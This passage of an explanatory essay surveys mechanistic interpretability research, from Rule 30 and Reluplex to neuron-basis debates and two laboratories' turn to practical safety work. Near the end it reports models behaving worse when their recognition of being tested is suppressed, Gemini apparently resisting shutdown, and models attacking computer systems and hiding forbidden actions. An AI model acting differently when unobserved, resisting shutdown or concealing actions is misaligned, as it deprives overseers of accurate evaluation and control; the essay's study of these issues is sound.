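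Wolfram connects this to *computational irreducibility*, which means that nothing predicts a process faster than running it. His favourite example, Rule 30, computes each new row of 0s and 1s from the row above:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Wolfram's Rule 30 generates rows of 0s and 1s, each from the row above. A new cell is 1 if either the cell above and to its left is 1 or at least one of the cells directly above and above right is 1, but not both. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The rule is short and every step is visible, yet the pattern soon looks random. Wolfram conjectures that there is no general shortcut for computing a distant row. If a network works like this, someone could know every operation in it and still be unable to explain why it gave an answer.

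The lack of a shortcut matters mainly for claims about all of a network's decisions, such as that a lender's network never penalises a postcode. For a single decision, anyone with the weights can run the network. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain pockets where shortcuts exist, and the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin looks like one of them. His argument doesn't establish how much of a large language model these pockets cover.

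In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) relied more on the record of past research. They compared AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour people cannot explain by following each small part. They also argued that a model too large for a person to comprehend is unlikely to compress into an explanation simple enough to understand. They cited a 2023 DeepMind study of how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The study took great effort, and its explanation held only partly when the researchers replaced the labels A, B, C and D with random letters.

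Hendrycks and Hiscott still wanted researchers to look inside models, but recommended starting from larger patterns, spread over many units, that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Steering and natural language autoencoders both fit this advice fairly well, since neither requires an account of how the network computes each step. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is strongest against the hope of explaining a model completely from its smallest parts.

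### How hard it is to check a network

Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks whose hidden units compute max(0, …), like the loan scorer's. They proved that it is *NP-complete* to determine whether any input in a given range produces a given kind of output. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that is always fast, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

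The proof turns a known puzzle into a network. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "x1 or x2 or not x3" and asks whether some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies them all. One hidden unit can check a condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3))

Here y is 0 if x1 and x2 are 0 and x3 is 1, which is the only way to break the condition, and otherwise y is 1. A network that adds up 100 such units outputs the number of conditions satisfied. Anyone who could quickly determine whether the output ever reaches 100 could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. (Katz and colleagues needed extra units to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

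The difficulty is the number of cases to check. Each hidden unit is either at zero or above it, and once we know which units are above zero, the network reduces to a weighted sum that is easy to check. The loan scorer has two hidden units, so it has at most four cases. A network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Yet Katz and colleagues also proved useful properties of real drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units. Their program ruled out most combinations without trying them. NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of a given size, so a particular network may be much easier to check.

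The result also doesn't distinguish networks from programs, because a few lines of ordinary code can encode the same puzzle. For programs that might run forever, Rice's theorem sets an even stricter limit. Programmers handle this by writing software in parts that they can check one at a time, but ordinary training does not favor networks with such parts.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

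People who disagree about whether anyone understands a network often also disagree about what counts as understanding it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes a measure of understanding. An explanation that captures how a network works should help someone prove a fact about the network with less work than checking every input.

Checking every case is one way to prove that the loan scorer approves everyone with an income from 1 to 2 and a debt from 0 to 1. If both inputs come in steps of 0.01, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 cases. Someone who understands the program can prove the same claim in one line. The shortfall is 0 and the debt subtracts at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. Someone who knows only that debt never subtracts more than 1 can write an equally short proof, but it shows only that the score is at least 0, which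 does not guarantee approval.

A good explanation therefore gives a proof that is short and tight, meaning the guarantee is close to the network's true performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's accuracy. Because the verifier checks the explanation against the weights, the bound holds even if the explanation is false, but a false explanation makes the bound loose or the proof long.

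Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to pick out the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. The network's single attention layer attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof based on this mechanism can consider only the 64³, or 262,144, combinations of the largest number, the second largest and the last number in the list, and assume the worst about the other numbers. For a list of ten numbers, there are about 10¹⁸ inputs but still only 262,144 of these combinations.

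Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But the researchers also found a serious obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves out many small irregularities in the weights, and a proof must allow for the worst case, in which the resulting errors all add up. If there are 1,000 errors of up to 0.01 each, the proof must allow for a total error of 10. If their directions were random, the total would typically be about 0.3. The researchers suggest giving up certainty and estimating the typical effect of such errors.

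These were one-layer networks without the token-by-token processing layers that a normal language model has, and the researchers learned nothing new from the proofs about how the networks worked. The experiment is more valuable as a standard, because it gives people who say they understand a larger network a way to show how much of it they understand.

### Building models that people can read

Researchers can also train networks to be readable, as Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). During training, they forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so each unit had few connections to others. They then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on one simple task at a time. The part that remained is called the *circuit* for that task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those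 in ordinary, or dense, networks that predicted text about as well.

One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same mark that opened it, single or double. An early layer detects that a quotation mark is present and which kind it is. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the network outputs the matching mark. A person can follow this like a short program. To check that the circuits were necessary, the researchers disabled only the units in a circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

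The following July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that many single weights in such networks also have their own explanations, which was not true of Pythia-70m, the dense network used for comparison. But Drori repeated the weight-sparse training and found that some of the small, readable circuits did not match what the network computed.

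Gao and colleagues trained some of their sparse networks alongside an existing dense network, with *bridges* that convert the activations of one into those of the other. This might let people study a dense network through a sparse one. For now, the sparse networks need too much computing power to replace the large models that people use, and their simplest circuits handle things like quotation marks.

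Many decisions about people, though, don't require a language model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also denied that choosing an interpretable model usually means losing accuracy. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and income, many different models tend to be about equally accurate, and a simple one is often among them.

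Rudin's best-known example is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, but not for anyone else. According to Rudin, the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts have used.

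Readers can see what is wrong with this rule. It flags an 18-year-old man with no record because of his age and sex, and it predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Being able to see these problems is an advantage, because a defendant's lawyer can raise them in court without hiring an expert. Rudin's case is much weaker for photographs and free text, where individual pixels and letters mean little and nobody has found a short rule that competes with a large network. But it is a strong reason to ask why a lender with a few dozen columns of data needs a model that requires the methods in this dispute.

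### The dispute over single neurons

A dense network might seem unreadable only because people have tried to read the wrong parts. The obvious parts are *neurons*, the hidden units in the layers that process each token separately. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers wrote on Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated things. This was the main reason for sparse autoencoders.

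Three years later, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence. He had helped produce some of that evidence, including a famous case in an image classifier where a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this to mean that information about the car was hidden in those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons.

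Cammarata estimated from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of jobs developed in related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so its uses might have seemed unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

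Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

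Other researchers had reached similar conclusions from different evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from a research programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had rejected neurons in 2023.

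Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John the Evangelist. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

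A person can understand every part of a machine and still be unable to follow it if too many parts are moving. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed per token.

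| | Smallest Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Largest Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons needed | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still rises. Someone who spent one second on each of those 286,000 neurons would need more than three days for a single token. An explanation can leave out most of them if their effects are minor or repetitive, but then it is again a summary that somebody has to show is faithful.

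Goodfire's sparsity figure also depends on which neurons are counted. The Qwen model sends each token to a few of many specialised groups of neurons, while one shared group handles every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared group untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under their method from 7.8% to about 18%, according to inneratom-ai's calculation.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviour. These results come from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that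 nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

### A large weight that only does harm

To read a network like a program, people also have to understand the connections between its parts. In August 2026, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic showed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that these connections can be misleading. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights that can complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output is the one to "utions".

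The fragment "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Someone reading the weights would naturally assume the largest one reflects something the network had learned.

Such *interference weights* arise because a network represents thousands of tokens and features with far fewer numbers. For example, three words could be represented with two numbers each, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We measure how strongly two words are connected by multiplying their directions entry by entry and adding the results. Each word has a connection of 1 to itself, as intended, and an unintended connection of −0.5 to each of the others, because three directions on a flat surface cannot all be at right angles to one another. The Anthropic model represents each of its 4,096 tokens with 256 numbers.

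Turner and colleagues wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. They then measured how much each connection affected the output and whether it improved predictions. The connections with the greatest effect overwhelmingly improved them. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average.

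That still leaves about 100 million connections. In a random sample of connections, nearly half helped predictions on average. Keeping only the 2.43% that provide 90% of the total help would leave about 8 million, which is more than the number of weights in the original network. The researchers suspect that the network would look simpler if it were described in better units. In 2025, Anthropic researchers wrote on Transformer Circuits Thread that whether interference can be ignored might be "the pivotal question" for reading a network as a whole. The new study suggests that it can be ignored, but that the description of even a tiny network would still be too long to read.

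The study is also relevant to Goodfire's claim. The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs directly from an input token to an output token, and both tokens have obvious meanings. Even if every neuron in a network were perfectly clear, people could still misread the connections between them without checking them against real text.

### Why two laboratories changed course

By then, one of the largest groups working on complete explanations had given up that aim. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that its team would instead work on specific safety problems with whatever methods solved them. The team had been disappointed by progress towards complete explanations, including its own.

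Sparse autoencoders were the main disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they rebuilt activations, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. The results on practical tasks were often weak. A classifier built on a few nameable features mostly did no better on unfamiliar data, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. They remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers knew what they wanted to find, collecting examples of it worked better.

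Google DeepMind drew on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare autoencoders with a simpler method. Anthropic had found that suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised its measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. The best direction for suppressing it came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and years of work on autoencoders had not produced a better one.

The team did not always need to look inside the model. Gemini had appeared to resist being shut down while it worked on maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested confusion about which instruction took priority, and when the team made clear that shutdown did, it always complied. The team no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than testing it from outside.

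It gave several reasons why a complete explanation still seemed far away. Autoencoders left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Backup components make the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work over many steps and use other software, so there is more to explain than one pass through a network. The team's impression is that networks contain some clear structure surrounded by many messy rules of thumb, and that nearly all the successes concern the clear structure.

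Anthropic made a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed partly because full understanding had proved difficult, but more because models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The company urgently needed to find out why and to build internal monitors.

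In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older goal against claims that it is dead. One of his reasons is that knowing the mechanism may help distinguish between explanations of a model's behaviour that can be hard to tell apart from outside. A practical method can succeed without providing that knowledge. For instance, steering Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests made it behave worse, but Google DeepMind notes that the steering direction might have contained something that caused misbehaviour. The team doubts this, and a full account of what the direction does would settle the question.

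Another objection is that important discoveries are hard to justify in advance. A team that drops any idea that hasn't produced results within a few weeks could abandon the one that would have worked. DeepMind's researchers concede that this might be true and disagree among themselves about how much open-ended work to do. They still think too many people in the field choose problems for their intellectual appeal. They also point out that a practical task can test understanding if it requires a prediction that only a correct explanation would produce.

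Google DeepMind answers "Maybe?" to the charge of giving up, and admits that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete explanation. It doesn't claim that the goal is impossible, and says others should keep pursuing it as one bet among several.
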